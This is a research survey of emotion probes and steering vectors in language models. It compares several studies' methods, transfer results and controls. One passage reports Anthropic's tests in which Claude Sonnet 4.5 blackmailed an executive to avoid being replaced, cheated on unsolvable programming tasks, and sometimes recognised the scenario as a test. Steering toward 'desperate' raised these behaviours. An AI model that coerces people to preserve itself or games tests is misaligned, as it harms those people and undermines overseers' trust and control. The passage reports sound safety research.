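The artificial dataset contains neutral sentences rewritten to express different emotions. There are nine classes, including neutral, envy and excitement. Reichman and colleagues found the directions in four steps:

1. Run each sentence through the model and average the activations over its tokens.
2. Subtract the average over all sentences.
3. Apply singular value decomposition, which finds perpendicular directions in order of how much the activations vary along them.
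4. Keep the first 50 directions as the emotional subspace.

None of these steps uses the emotion labels, so the method relies on the rewriting to make emotion the main difference between sentences. But the nine class averages span at most eight dimensions once their common mean is subtracted, so many of the 50 directions probably also reflect topic or wording.

The first direction runs from anger and fear to happiness, excitement and surprise, which looks like valence. Reichman and colleagues interpret the second as a sense of control and the fourth as arousal. In Llama before instruction tuning, the order of the emotions along the first direction is fairly stable across layers, with an average rank correlation of 0.87.

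They also tested single neurons. In an average layer of the same model, 75 per cent of the neurons separated one emotion from the others with an AUROC above 0.9. The figure was already 76 per cent in the first layer, which suggests that the texts are easy to tell apart by their words.

### Human writing in six languages

The human-written texts come from eight datasets: GoEmotions, the six-emotion Twitter set, English news headlines, English and Spanish tweets about events, German plays from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, Hindi short stories, Italian comments from YouTube and Facebook, and French texts for children. They cover six languages including English, although the abstract gives the number as five.

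In the table, the cosine compares an emotion's average activation in the human texts with its average in the artificial ones. The accuracy is for a linear probe that uses only the 50 directions from the artificial sentences. Each cell gives the figure for English and then for the other languages.

| Model | Cosine | Distance ratio | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 / 0.84 | 0.97 / 0.96 | 0.47 / 0.40 |
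| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.93 / 0.94 | 0.78 / 1.01 | 0.40 / 0.45 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.88 / 0.83 | 1.46 / 1.35 | 0.42 / 0.45 |
| OLMo 2, instruction-tuned | 0.90 / 0.89 | badly off in 47% / 51% of layers | 0.47 / 0.45 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.94 / 0.93 | 1.11 / 1.18 | 0.39 / 0.45 |

Guessing among nine equally common classes would give an accuracy of 0.11. Reichman and colleagues describe the probes as above chance, but they don't report a chance level for each dataset, and 0.11 is too low a baseline for an unbalanced one. In the six-emotion Twitter set, always answering "joy" is right about 35 per cent of the time. They also don't report how well a probe does when trained on the human texts themselves, so the table doesn't show how much accuracy the probes lose in transfer. The loss is probably large, since Di Palma and colleagues reached 87 per cent on the Twitter set with a probe trained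 on it.

Changing the language doesn't seem to be the main problem, since three of the five models did better on the other languages than on English. This comparison is rough because the datasets differ in their classes and class proportions.

The distance ratio, which the paper calls average distortion, divides distances between human texts with the same emotion by the corresponding distances in the artificial data. The ideal value is 1, but ratios of 0.5 and 1.5 also average to 1, so the paper reports measures of spread too. For comparison, Reichman and colleagues applied the same measures to school maths problems in the instruction-tuned Llama and found an average ratio of 29, far from anything in the table. Another measure, Stress-2, divides the sum of squared differences between the two sets of distances by the total squared distance. The maths problems scored 0.28, only slightly worse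 than the 0.22 for emotional texts, so a low Stress-2 is weak evidence of shared emotional structure.

The instruction-tuned OLMo has the worst distances of the five models, and Reichman and colleagues call its emotion spaces for different datasets "essentially mutually unintelligible". But its cosines are about 0.9, and its probe accuracy on English ties for the best in the table. Evidently, distances can change a lot without making a linear probe less accurate.

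The high cosines may also partly reflect a large component that the activations of all texts in a model tend to share. The paper's description of the cosine doesn't mention subtracting this component. If the average for anger were (3, 1, 0) in one dataset and (3, 0, 1) in another, the cosine would be 0.9 because of the shared 3, even though the parts specific to anger are perpendicular. Comparing anger in one dataset with joy in another would show how much of the similarity comes from emotion.

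### Directions exchanged between datasets

In *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026) compared transferred directions with directions from the same dataset. For each emotion, they paired up to 200 texts expressing it with texts expressing another emotion, and subtracted the last-token activations within each pair. The first principal component of these differences is the direction for that emotion. They scored it by pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the text with the target emotion has the larger projection onto the direction. This is close to an AUROC.

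They took the transferred directions from short second-person scenarios that a language model had written to evoke a given emotion in the reader without using emotion words. They applied these directions to people's descriptions of events that had made them feel an emotion, the same descriptions with the emotion words masked, everyday dialogues, and the six-emotion Twitter set. The table averages their results over six emotions, or five for tweets, which have no disgust label.

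| Texts tested | Llama 3.1 8B, own directions | Llama, transferred | Gemma 2 9B, own directions | Gemma, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event descriptions | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Same, emotion words masked | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Dialogues | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Tweets | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

Here, directions computed from one dataset work almost as well on another. This result is stronger than it looks because the test pairs were reshuffled training texts, which should favour a dataset's own directions. On tweets, the directions from the artificial scenarios did slightly better than those from the tweets. Noisy tweet labels are a plausible explanation, since they would make a direction computed from 200 pairs less accurate.

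The figures have a weakness, because Maheswaran and Desarkar report the best layer separately for each emotion and dataset, whereas a probe for new data would need a layer chosen in advance. For the transferred directions, the best layer ranged from 19 to 31 in Llama and from 23 to 39 in Gemma. Maheswaran and Desarkar also moved directions only from the artificial scenarios to the other texts, so it is unclear whether directions from tweets would work on dialogues.

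Reichman and colleagues' classifiers appear to do much worse than these directions, perhaps partly because the two studies used different tests. If a new dataset adds the same vector c to every activation, perhaps because its texts are shorter or more formal, the score for anger changes by w(anger)·c and the score for joy by w(joy)·c. If joy gains more, a classifier that picks the highest score may label nearly every text "joy", even though both directions still rank the texts correctly. The pairwise test compares texts from the same dataset, so the shift cancels. The harder choice among nine classes may also contribute to the gap. If such shifts explain part of it, the directions transfer better than the complete classifiers, which would need recalibrating on each new dataset.

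Maheswaran and Desarkar also plotted the cosines between each dataset's directions and those from the artificial scenarios. In Gemma's early layers the cosines were low and sometimes negative, but in the later layers of both models they were high, especially for happiness and anger. The prompt may explain the high cosines. It placed each text between a question about the text's emotion and the word "Answer:", and the activation came from the last token, where the later layers compute the next word. The direction for anger may therefore be largely the direction for answering "anger", which would be the same whatever the text. Reichman and colleagues' probes are less prone to this problem because they average over all the tokens of a sentence.

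Individual neurons transferred much less well. Maheswaran and Desarkar found roughly 100 to 300 emotion-specific neurons per layer in each dataset, but only 10 to 20 were shared by all the datasets, and fewer than 10 when the prompt gave no instruction.

### What a score on tweets measures

Maheswaran and Desarkar also trained ordinary logistic regressions within each dataset, again on the last token. They trained on 6,000 tweets and tested on 2,000. They compared a prompt containing only the tweet, one that also asked for its emotion, and one that added two worked examples. The table gives the accuracy at the best layer.

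| Model | Tweet only | With a question | With a question and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.75 |

Adding a question about the emotion to the prompt raised accuracy by 20 to 26 points. Without the question, accuracy on tweets in Llama 8B peaked by layer 3 and then slowly declined. Maheswaran and Desarkar argue that the question keeps the emotion represented until the last layer because predicting the next word requires it. They think this explains why earlier studies disagreed about which layers represent emotion. But when they tried a longer wording of the same question as a control for prompt length, accuracy in Llama 8B was only 0.58. Such a large difference between two wordings of one question is hard to explain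 by the information the model has about the tweets.

Larger models weren't more accurate, and no probe in the table was as accurate as the layer-0 probe of Di Palma and colleagues. That probe probably relied on individual words, which works well on this dataset because of how it was made.

People who add an emotion hashtag to a tweet are likely to name the emotion in the rest of the tweet too. The dataset then contains many tweets that state the emotion and few in which a reader has to infer it. A probe that only detects emotion words will do well on such tweets, and a random split won't reveal the problem, because the same words appear in the training and test sets. Reichman and colleagues quote a tweet whose writer "didnt feel impatient" in a long queue. A probe that relies on the word "impatient" would give this tweet a higher score for anger.

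Hashtags can also lower a score, because some are ironic and others describe only part of what the writer feels. If a tenth of the test labels are wrong and the errors are random, even a perfect probe will score only 90 per cent. Random errors lower the score and lexical shortcuts raise it, so accuracy alone isn't enough to tell how large either effect is.

Class imbalance is a separate problem. Of the 2,000 test tweets, 695 are labelled joy and 581 sadness, but only 159 love and 66 surprise. A probe that never predicted love or surprise but labelled every other tweet correctly would still score 89 per cent. Averaging the accuracy of the six emotions equally would lower its score to 67 per cent.

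*Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) balances the classes before training its probes, which are small neural networks. However, its labels come from a language model, so a high score means the probes agree with another model's judgment, and some of that agreement may come from shortcuts that model used in labeling.

### Situations without emotion words

Masking the emotion words in the event descriptions lowered probe accuracy, but most of it remained. In Llama 8B, the best logistic regression scored 0.81 on the original descriptions and 0.73 on the masked ones when the prompt asked for the emotion. When the prompt didn't ask, it scored 0.73 and 0.67, respectively. Guessing among the six equally common emotions would give an accuracy of 0.17.

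Maheswaran and Desarkar trained new probes on the masked texts, so their result shows only that the model encodes emotion from situations. A probe trained on the original texts may still rely on emotion words. Checking this would require freezing that probe and testing it on the masked versions. The evaluation of the transferred directions comes closer to such a test. These directions were computed from scenarios without emotion words and scored 0.93 and 0.94 on masked descriptions by other writers, so words like "furious" can't explain the scores.

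An experimenter could hold out vocabulary by training the anger probe on tweets containing "angry" and "furious", then testing it on tweets that express anger only with words absent from the probe's training data, such as "resentful". If accuracy fell to chance, that would indicate that the probe had memorised a list of words. A small drop would be less conclusive, because the language model has already learned that "resentful" and "angry" are related, so a direction for angry words could pass the test. Texts that describe only a situation, without emotion words, are therefore a stricter test.

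For *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) wrote 96 vignettes that convey eight emotions without emotion words. In one, a kitchen table is set for two, with one plate untouched and an urn across from it. Keeman compared probes on these vignettes with probes on 80 event descriptions containing emotion words, in six Llama and Gemma models. The AUROC for telling the eight emotions apart was 1 to 2 per cent lower on the vignettes in the models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, and 5 to 7 per cent lower in those with 1 billion. The probes separated emotional vignettes from neutral ones perfectly in every model.

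These results are encouraging, but the test is small and one person wrote all the vignettes. Each emotion appears in three topics, with four vignettes per topic, so a random split leaves vignettes on the same topic in both the training and test data. Testing the probes on a topic left out of training entirely would be stricter.

Keeman also copied activations from texts with emotion words into the model's runs on texts without them. This improved the model's classifications whichever emotion the source text expressed. Keeman concludes that the copying transfers a signal that something emotional is happening, but not which emotion it is. If that is right, a probe could transfer well between emotional and neutral texts and still confuse fear with grief.

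Maheswaran and Desarkar's last dataset, EmoBench, is much harder. It has 200 scenarios, often with several people, mixed feelings or unfamiliar customs, and the model has to choose among six answers. Llama 8B chose correctly 26.5 per cent of the time when it answered directly and 42.5 per cent when it reasoned first. Gemma 9B scored 43.5 and 45.5 per cent. Telling the models the cause of the emotion helped, raising Llama's score with reasoning to 62 per cent. Even with the correct emotion in the prompt, Llama chose the wrong answer about 15 per cent of the time.

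Some of the errors are debatable. In one scenario, a man who loves whiskey gulps down a cocktail, wrinkles his nose, thanks his friend and asks for another. The official answer is joy and excitement. After reasoning about the wrinkled nose, Llama chose joy and disapproval, which many readers would accept. Maheswaran and Desarkar did not train probes on EmoBench, so the models' activations might still contain the right emotion when their answers are wrong.

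### Accuracy can transfer between different directions

Successful transfer doesn't show that two datasets share one direction for anger. For example, suppose that one coordinate of the activation records angry words and another records infuriating situations. In a set of tweets, only the words distinguish angry texts from the rest, so a probe trained on the tweets has the direction (1, 0). In a set of stories without emotion words, only the situations distinguish the angry texts, so a probe trained on the stories has the direction (0, 1).

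Both probes would reach an AUROC of 0.92 on event descriptions that contain both clues, if angry texts differed from the others by two standard deviations on each coordinate. Both would therefore transfer, although the cosine between them is 0. On the stories, the tweet probe's AUROC would fall to 0.5. Success on one new dataset therefore shows that the probe's clue is present there, but gives little evidence about which clue it is.

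Similar directions don't guarantee accuracy either, because a shift between datasets can make a classifier mislabel examples even when all its directions are still right. The distance ratio can't be used to tell whether directions match, because rotating all of a dataset's activations leaves every distance unchanged. The ratio can be exactly 1 even if anger lies along perpendicular directions in the two datasets.

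Separating these possibilities requires measuring transfer both ways and the cosine between the two probes, at a layer fixed in advance. Ablating the tweet probe's direction from the activations on the event descriptions would be a useful further check. If this also disables the story probe, the two probes rely on overlapping information. In the example above, the story probe would be unaffected. Maheswaran and Desarkar found both good transfer and similar directions in the later layers, which is the best evidence so far for a shared direction. However, they read the activations where the model was about to name the emotion. Repeating the comparison on the tokens of the text itself would show whether the agreement depends on reading the activations at that position.

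## Turning emotion probes into steering vectors

Of four recent studies that both read emotions from a model's activations and steer the model with emotion vectors, only one uses its probes' weights as the steering vectors. The other three compute their vectors by subtracting one average activation from another. All four report some success, but their tests and controls differ too much to compare their success rates directly.

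### A joy–anger probe in Llama 3 70B

In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber gave three models comments from GoEmotions and asked each model to choose the emotion from a randomly ordered list. They kept only the comments that the model labelled correctly, which was 21.3 per cent of them for Llama 3 70B, the largest model, and averaged the activations over the prompt tokens. They then trained a logistic regression for each pair of emotions, with equal numbers of comments for both, and tested it on a fifth of the data.

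Accuracy averaged over all pairs was above 0.9 at every layer of Gemma 2 9B and ranged from about 0.55 to 0.89 across the layers of Mistral 7B. For Llama, the paper shows the accuracies only as a graph. The selection of comments probably raises these scores, because comments that a model had mislabelled lay closer to the boundary between the correct emotion and the model's answer, and the probes would make more mistakes on them.

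Choi and Weber used the accuracies as distances, placing two emotions further apart if the probe separated them more accurately. A two-dimensional map of these distances looks like a V, with neutral at the point, positive emotions along one arm and negative ones along the other. Maps from human ratings have a similar shape, because people rate both very pleasant and very unpleasant emotions as more arousing than neutral ones. To test the resemblance, they fitted each layer's map to published human ratings and compared the fit with that for shuffled emotion labels. In Llama, the fit was better than chance at 34 of 80 layers, compared with about four expected by luck. These results aren't independent, because neighbouring layers have similar activations, but the fit was also better than chance at most layers of Gemma and about half of Mistral's.

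The V is only a small part of the geometry. If the probes separated all 20 emotions in the Gemma analysis equally well, every emotion would be equally far from every other, and the points would spread evenly over 19 dimensions. The effective number of dimensions was about 17, close to 19. This is partly because the analysis used accuracy as a distance, and accuracies between 0.9 and 1 give similar distances. The human-like arrangement doesn't depend on that choice, since it also appeared when Choi and Weber measured the cosine distances between average activations.

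For steering, they scaled the weight vector of Llama's joy and anger probe to length one. They added this vector at the three layers where the probe's accuracy had risen most from the layer before, and prompted the model with "Write one sentence." They also tried steering through neutral, by combining a direction from the opposite emotion to neutral with one from neutral to the target. They hoped this detour would keep the activations in a range the model normally produces, since a straight line from joy to anger crosses the empty space between the arms of the V.

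Three raters, recruited from the authors' personal networks, scored 20 sentences per condition from 1 to 10 without knowing which was which.

| Steering | Valence | Coherence | Recognisable English words | Expletives among those words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards joy | 7.88 | 8.68 | 100% | 0% |
| Towards joy, through neutral | 6.70 | 8.22 | 99% | 0% |
| Towards anger | 1.07 | 2.47 | 46% | 41% |
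| Towards anger, through neutral | 1.08 | 2.40 | 53% | 43% |

Valence averaged 7.29 across the two joy conditions and 1.08 across the two anger conditions, and the raters agreed closely. The probe comes from a task in which Llama labelled other people's comments, so the direction evidently carries over from reading to writing.

The table shows less about anger than the valence ratings suggest, because text in which over half the words aren't English is not angry prose. The direction may mainly promote swearing. Angry Reddit comments probably contain far more swear words than joyful ones, so a probe trained on them would pick this up, much as the Yelp vectors picked up food. The generation settings may also have made the text worse, since a strong penalty on repeated words pushes a model that strongly favours a few expletives towards increasingly strange alternatives.

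The result for joy has a different weakness. Choi and Weber didn't rate any unsteered sentences, and a chat model asked for one sentence may write something pleasant without steering. If its unsteered sentences would also score about 7.9, the joy vector had no effect. The experiment shows that scores differ between steering one way and steering the other, but not how much each changes the score.

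Steering to neutral first didn't make the angry text more coherent. This is a weak test of the idea, because adding two vectors to the same activation has the same effect as adding their sum. Unless the two steps take place at different layers, the activation moves straight to a different endpoint without passing through the neutral region.

The probe's weights may also be closer to a mean difference than the method suggests. Llama had correctly labelled only 223 joyful comments, so after balancing the classes the probe had about 360 training examples for 8,192 weights. Choi and Weber penalised large weights to limit overfitting. When classes are balanced, a stronger penalty turns the weights of a logistic regression towards the mean difference. The paper doesn't report the cosine between the probe's weights and the mean difference, so the success of these weights isn't evidence that trained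 probes steer better or worse than mean differences.

### A perfect probe at layer 0

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, steered a much smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, with class averages. GPT-4o-mini wrote 160 everyday scenarios, each with a good, a neutral and a bad outcome, for a total of 480 events described without explicit emotion words. Wang and colleagues gave Llama every event six times, always with a system prompt such as "Always reply in anger." Whenever the reply expressed the requested emotion, they recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt.

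For each event, they subtracted the average activation over the six emotions from each emotion's activation, to remove what the six prompts had in common. They then averaged the results for each emotion over all events, subtracted the overall mean and scaled each vector to length one. At layer 0, a linear probe told the six emotions apart with an F1 score of 1.0. F1 combines precision and recall, so a score of 1.0 means the probe made no errors.

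This score is too high to be evidence of an emotion representation. For each event, the six prompts differ only in the emotion word in the system prompt. Layer 0 includes an attention step, through which the last token can pick up a trace of that word. Subtracting the average over the six prompts removes the event and leaves mostly this trace. The probe then only has to distinguish six words that always occur in the same place. It would probably do equally well if the prompts said "Always reply in French" or "Always reply in Dutch", and that score would not be evidence that layer 0 represents the French language.

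Keeping emotion words out of the events doesn't help, because the system prompt contains them. A better test would be to train the probe on prompts that name the emotion and apply it to prompts that only describe it, such as an instruction to write like someone who has just been cheated. The paper also doesn't say whether the F1 score comes from held-out examples. There are at most 2,880 activations with 3,072 coordinates each, so a perfect score on the training examples would mean very little.

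The same objection does not apply to the steering results. Wang and colleagues removed the emotion instruction, used 480 new events, and added the vectors for layers 11 to 20 at the last token of the prompt. The vector added at each layer was 8/√3072, or about 14 per cent, of the length of the activation. GPT-4o-mini judged that 91.22 per cent of the replies had the intended emotional style. The researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5 7B. The table compares steering with telling the model which emotion to express.

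| Emotion | Llama, told | Llama, steered | Qwen, told | Qwen, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 100.0% | 93.3% | 95.8% | 0.6% |
| Sadness | 99.8% | 96.0% | 87.3% | 4.9% |
| Happiness | 97.5% | 99.6% | 90.8% | 93.3% |
| Fear | 99.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% | 0.0% |
| Surprise | 97.5% | 67.7% | 94.2% | 92.6% |
| Disgust | 99.4% | 93.8% | 88.3% | 3.7% |

The emotion in Llama's replies can't come from an emotion word in the prompt, since the prompt no longer contained one. A third of the events also had good outcomes, which would rarely provoke anger without steering. The vectors therefore change the tone of the replies. They may still represent an instruction to sound angry more than anger itself, since either would produce angry replies. Testing the vectors on angry text written by other people, as in the transfer experiments, would help distinguish the two.

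Wang and colleagues suggest that safety training makes Qwen resist negative emotions. That seems unlikely to be the full explanation, because Qwen expressed anger in 96 per cent of its replies when told to. Their second method strengthens selected neurons and attention heads instead of adding a vector to the residual stream. At double strength, it produced disgust in all of Qwen's replies, but anger in only 18 per cent. The poor results with vectors may therefore have more to do with the choice of layers and strength than with safety training. The paper also doesn't report rates without steering, and a model that answers most messages cheerfully could be rated happy without it.

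### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The most extensive of the four studies, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026), comes from Anthropic and examines the company's own model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had the model write stories in which a character experiences a given emotion, with 1,200 stories across 100 topics for each of 171 emotions. They averaged the activations in each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. An emotion's vector is the average over its stories minus the average over all emotions.

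They then ran the model on emotionally neutral text, found the directions along which its activations varied most, and removed them from the emotion vectors. This is a sensible precaution against the problem with Yelp, because differences among neutral texts probably reflect topic or format. Removing these directions made the scores less noisy from token to token but didn't change the main findings.

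The same vectors serve as probes and for steering, so the probe and steering directions match by construction here too. Sofroniew and colleagues tested the vectors as probes on a large collection of other documents, and the highest-scoring passages expressed the corresponding emotion. The vectors also responded to messages that imply an emotion without naming it. In another test, a user reports having taken Tylenol and feeling great, and only the dose changes, so individual words can hardly explain a difference in scores. In the later layers, the score for "terrified" was higher at 8,000 milligrams, a dangerous dose, than at 1,000.

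A trained classifier did less well. Sofroniew and colleagues wanted a probe for what a character feels even when the character hides it or talks about something else, so they trained a logistic regression on dialogues written for this purpose. On held-out dialogues, it chose the right emotion out of 15 between 39 and 83 per cent of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 7 per cent for guessing. But on ordinary documents, the passages it scored highest had little discernible emotional content. The researchers suspect that the probe had learned quirks of the artificial dialogues, which testing on held-out dialogues would not have revealed.

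The researchers first tested steering on Claude's stated preferences. The model chose between pairs drawn from 64 activities, and the researchers used its choices to give each activity an Elo score, the rating used to rank chess players. They then steered with 35 emotion vectors, one at a time, while the model read half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. Across the 35 emotions, the effect of steering correlated at 0.85 with how well the emotion's probe score had predicted preferences without steering.

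This correlation is better evidence than any single successful steering result. All 35 vectors were equally strong, so a general disturbance of the activations can't explain why some raised the scores and others lowered them. The vectors that best tracked the model's preferences also changed them most, which directly connects reading and steering.

Other tests concerned behaviour that Anthropic wants to prevent. In one, the model works as an email assistant at a company, learns that it is about to be replaced, and discovers that the executive responsible is having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed him in 22 per cent of trials. Steering towards "desperate" with a vector 5 per cent as long as the activation raised this to 72 per cent, and steering away from "calm" raised it to 66 per cent. Steering the opposite way in each case lowered it to zero. The researchers used an earlier version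 of the model because the released one too often recognised the scenario as a test.

On programming tasks that no honest solution could pass, the model cheated in about 5 per cent of attempts when steered strongly against "desperate" and in about 70 per cent when steered strongly towards it. In the example the paper prints, the steered model's text shows no sign of desperation. A classifier or a reader judging the tone of the output, as in the studies of Konen and colleagues and Diallo and colleagues, would have missed this effect.

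Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common, so valence alone doesn't explain the behaviour. Steering towards anger raised the blackmail rate at low strength but lowered it at high strength, where the model revealed the affair to the whole company instead of using it as a threat. The relationship between steering strength and behaviour is therefore linear only over a limited range.

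Outsiders can't repeat these experiments on Claude because Anthropic doesn't give access to its activations, but they can test the reasoning with other tools. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) tested the claim that the vectors represent emotion concepts and not only words this way. Anthropic's instructions for the stories banned the emotion word and its synonyms. The replication followed the same procedure with new stories, but it also represented each story as an average of static word vectors. A static word vector is a list of numbers that stays the same for a word in every context and is derived from the words that tend to occur near it.

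Averages of static vectors were enough to identify the emotions, including on new topics and with the emotion word banned. Most of this worked even with only the static vectors for the emotion words, though directions computed from stories did better by 0.04 to 0.13 in AUROC. A story about a desperate man can mention arrest, unemployment and a departing wife, and such words often occur near "desperate" in ordinary text. Identifying a story's emotion when the story doesn't name it is therefore weak evidence for an abstract concept of that emotion. The Tylenol test is stronger evidence, because an average of static vectors could reflect the danger only through the number. The replication didn't involve steering, so Anthropic's results on behaviour still lack an independent check on the same model.

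*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) proposes another interpretation of the steering results, in which the vectors capture part of how the model represents its situation. They line up with emotion words because people use such words to describe situations. The "desperate" vector could then represent having little time and no good options. Adding it would make blackmail more likely under either interpretation, so the steering experiments don't show which is right. Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that details of the stories may partly confound their vectors.

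### A speech model that can tell anger from surprise but not produce either

An emotion that can be read from a model's activations can't always be steered, although the results so far could suggest otherwise. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (Kuli, 2026) shows a clear example in Moshi, a speech model that listens and talks at the same time. Kuli replaced Moshi's own output with recordings of ten people speaking in an angry, happy, sad, surprised or neutral voice, and recorded the activations near the end of each recording. The steering vector for an emotion is the average activation for that emotion minus the average for neutral speech.

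A logistic regression on the same kind of activations distinguished angry, happy and surprised speech with an accuracy of 0.661 at layer 8 and 0.678 at layer 24, compared with 0.333 for guessing. Each test used speakers who weren't in the training data, so the probe can't have relied on recognising voices. Angry and surprised speech were especially easy to tell apart, with accuracies of 0.908 and 0.875.

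Kuli then steered Moshi while it read out 720 emotionally neutral sentences. A separate speech model, emotion2vec, estimated the probability of each emotion from the audio.

| Steered towards | Angry | Happy | Sad | Surprised | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.001 | 0.163 | 0.035 | 0.004 | 0.635 |
| Anger | 0.177 | 0.328 | 0.032 | 0.084 | 0.042 |
| Happiness | 0.007 | 0.481 | 0.057 | 0.276 | 0.018 |
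| Sadness | 0.008 | 0.037 | 0.650 | 0.015 | 0.134 |
| Surprise | 0.002 | 0.463 | 0.186 | 0.136 | 0.013 |

Only the happiness and sadness vectors mainly produced the intended emotion. The anger and surprise vectors mostly made Moshi sound happy. The same happened when it answered in its own words.

The steering vectors for anger, happiness and surprise point in similar directions. At layer 24, the cosine between anger and happiness is 0.69. This is compatible with an accurate probe because the probe and the steering vector use different comparisons. Write m for the average activation of each class. Then

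v(angry) = m(angry) − m(neutral)

v(happy) = m(happy) − m(neutral)

m(angry) − m(happy) = v(angry) − v(happy)

Both steering vectors include whatever angry and happy speech have in common, such as more energy than neutral speech, but this shared part cancels in the last line. A probe that separates anger from happiness can rely on the remaining difference, which is quite large. If both steering vectors have length L and their cosine is 0.69, the angry and happy averages are L√(2 − 2 × 0.69), or 0.79L, apart, compared with L between each average and neutral.

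However, much of that distance depends on who is speaking. Kuli computed the vectors separately for two groups of five speakers. One group's anger vector had a cosine of 0.65 with the other group's anger vector and 0.60 with its surprise vector. Under a rough model that splits each vector into three parts, these cosines imply that 60 per cent of the anger vector's squared length is common to anger and surprise, 5 per cent is specific to anger but the same for all speakers, and 35 per cent depends on the speakers.

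The probe can concentrate on the 5 per cent that distinguishes anger from surprise, while steering adds the whole vector, including the part shared with other emotions, which is about three and a half times as long as the specific part. The same is true of the Yelp vectors, except that their shared part is about food. The sadness vector is much less similar to the others, which fits its better steering result.

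If this explanation is right, removing some of the shared component should help. Kuli estimated a direction shared by the emotion vectors and removed half of each vector's component along it, keeping the steering strength the same. On a smaller set of 240 sentences, the probability of anger rose from 0.184 to 0.288, and that of happiness fell from 0.334 to 0.162. Removing the whole component left anger at only 0.016, so the shared component is also necessary for sounding angry. For surprise, removing it only made the results worse. The shared direction therefore explains only part of the failure.

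Part of the problem is Moshi's voice. When Kuli had the model reproduce real angry recordings, their average anger score fell from 0.791 to 0.315, so even an ideal steering vector might not make it sound very angry. Steering towards sadness may also have worked less well than it seems. The steered speech scored 0.650, or 145 per cent of the 0.448 for real sad speech, but Kuli excluded near-silent clips only from the steered speech. Another set of sad recordings, with such clips removed, scored 0.720. No people listened to the results, and steering often made the words much harder to recognise.

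The natural next experiment would be to steer with the probe's weights, which Kuli didn't do. The weights that separate anger from happiness should contain little of what the two emotions have in common. Anger disappeared when Kuli removed that common part completely, so these weights might turn happy speech into angry speech but fail to make neutral speech sound angry.

### What successful steering with probe weights establishes

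When adding a probe's weights changes the output as the label predicts, the later layers must respond to something along that direction. It may still be a poor direction for steering, as a simple approximation makes clear. Let g be the direction in which a small push increases the emotion in the output fastest. A push of strength a along a probe direction w then has an effect of about

a × (effect per unit of push along g) × cos(w, g)

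Any direction that has a positive cosine with the best direction, g, steers the model to some extent. In Llama 3 70B, with 8,192 coordinates, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.011 with g, positive or negative. A probe direction with a cosine of 0.1 would have nine times that effect, but only a tenth of the effect of g. Steering ten times as strongly would make up the difference, if the text stayed coherent. A probe direction can therefore have a visible effect at one chosen strength and still lie 84 degrees from g.

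The approximation holds only for small pushes. Large ones can change the text in ways that have little to do with g, so they need a random-direction control, which Choi and Weber's experiment lacks. If random pushes of the same size also garbled Llama's sentences, much of the incoherence under anger would come from the size of the push; if not, it would be specific to the anger direction. A random push is unlikely to produce the swearing, so the control would probably not overturn the basic result, but it would show how much of the drop in valence comes from broken text.

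Kuli added four random directions to Moshi at the same strength, and the probability of happiness stayed between 0.159 and 0.237, close to the 0.181 without steering on the same sentences. The emotion vectors therefore have effects that random directions don't, but this control can't show that a vector is specific to one emotion. The anger and surprise vectors pass it as easily as the others, although they mostly produce happiness. To show that a vector is specific, an experimenter has to compare it with equally strong vectors for other emotions, as Sofroniew and colleagues did with their 35.

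A vector that passes both tests may still not be what the model relies on when it writes angry text without steering, and only ablation can test that. Wang and colleagues ablated neurons and attention heads while Llama followed an instruction to express an emotion, but they measured how far the activation moved along the emotion vector, not whether the reply still sounded angry. They had also chosen the neurons because they write strongly along that vector, so ablating them was almost guaranteed to reduce that movement. In Qwen, switching off one randomly chosen attention head per layer lowered the score by 129 points, while switching off the head they had identified as most important for anger lowered it by 119.

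## Tweets and reviews: emotion directions tested against sentiment

Khan and colleagues ran ablation and steering tests on the same emotion directions and measured how closely those directions match a sentiment direction. They used two very small models, the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion and 3 billion parameters. The models' activations have 896 and 2,048 coordinates, respectively.

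The emotion directions come from GoEmotions comments that have a single label. Four of the emotions are pleasant (joy, love, excitement and gratitude) and four are unpleasant (sadness, anger, fear and disgust). Each direction is the average activation for one emotion minus the mean of the other seven averages. The researchers chose layer 14 in one model and layer 18 in the other, based on how well the directions told emotions apart in GoEmotions and in a separate set of conversations. They didn't use sentiment labels for this choice, so they can't have picked a layer because emotion and sentiment agree there.

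### Predicting sentiment from eight emotion scores

Khan and colleagues computed emotion scores for each text by averaging its token activations and projecting the result onto each of the eight directions. They then trained a logistic regression on labeled tweets or film sentences to predict sentiment from the eight scores. The table gives its accuracy on new texts from the same dataset, excluding neutral tweets. For the "cleaned" directions, the researchers had removed a component that is common in neutral text.

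| What the probe receives | TweetEval, 0.5B | TweetEval, 3B | SST-2, 0.5B | SST-2, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion scores | 88.66% | 90.70% | 81.88% | 79.13% |
| Emotion scores, cleaned directions | 87.99% | 90.09% | 81.77% | 78.21% |
| Scores along random directions | 53.11% | 54.22% | 63.08% | 62.00% |
| The whole activation | 91.70% | 93.46% | 89.11% | 91.28% |

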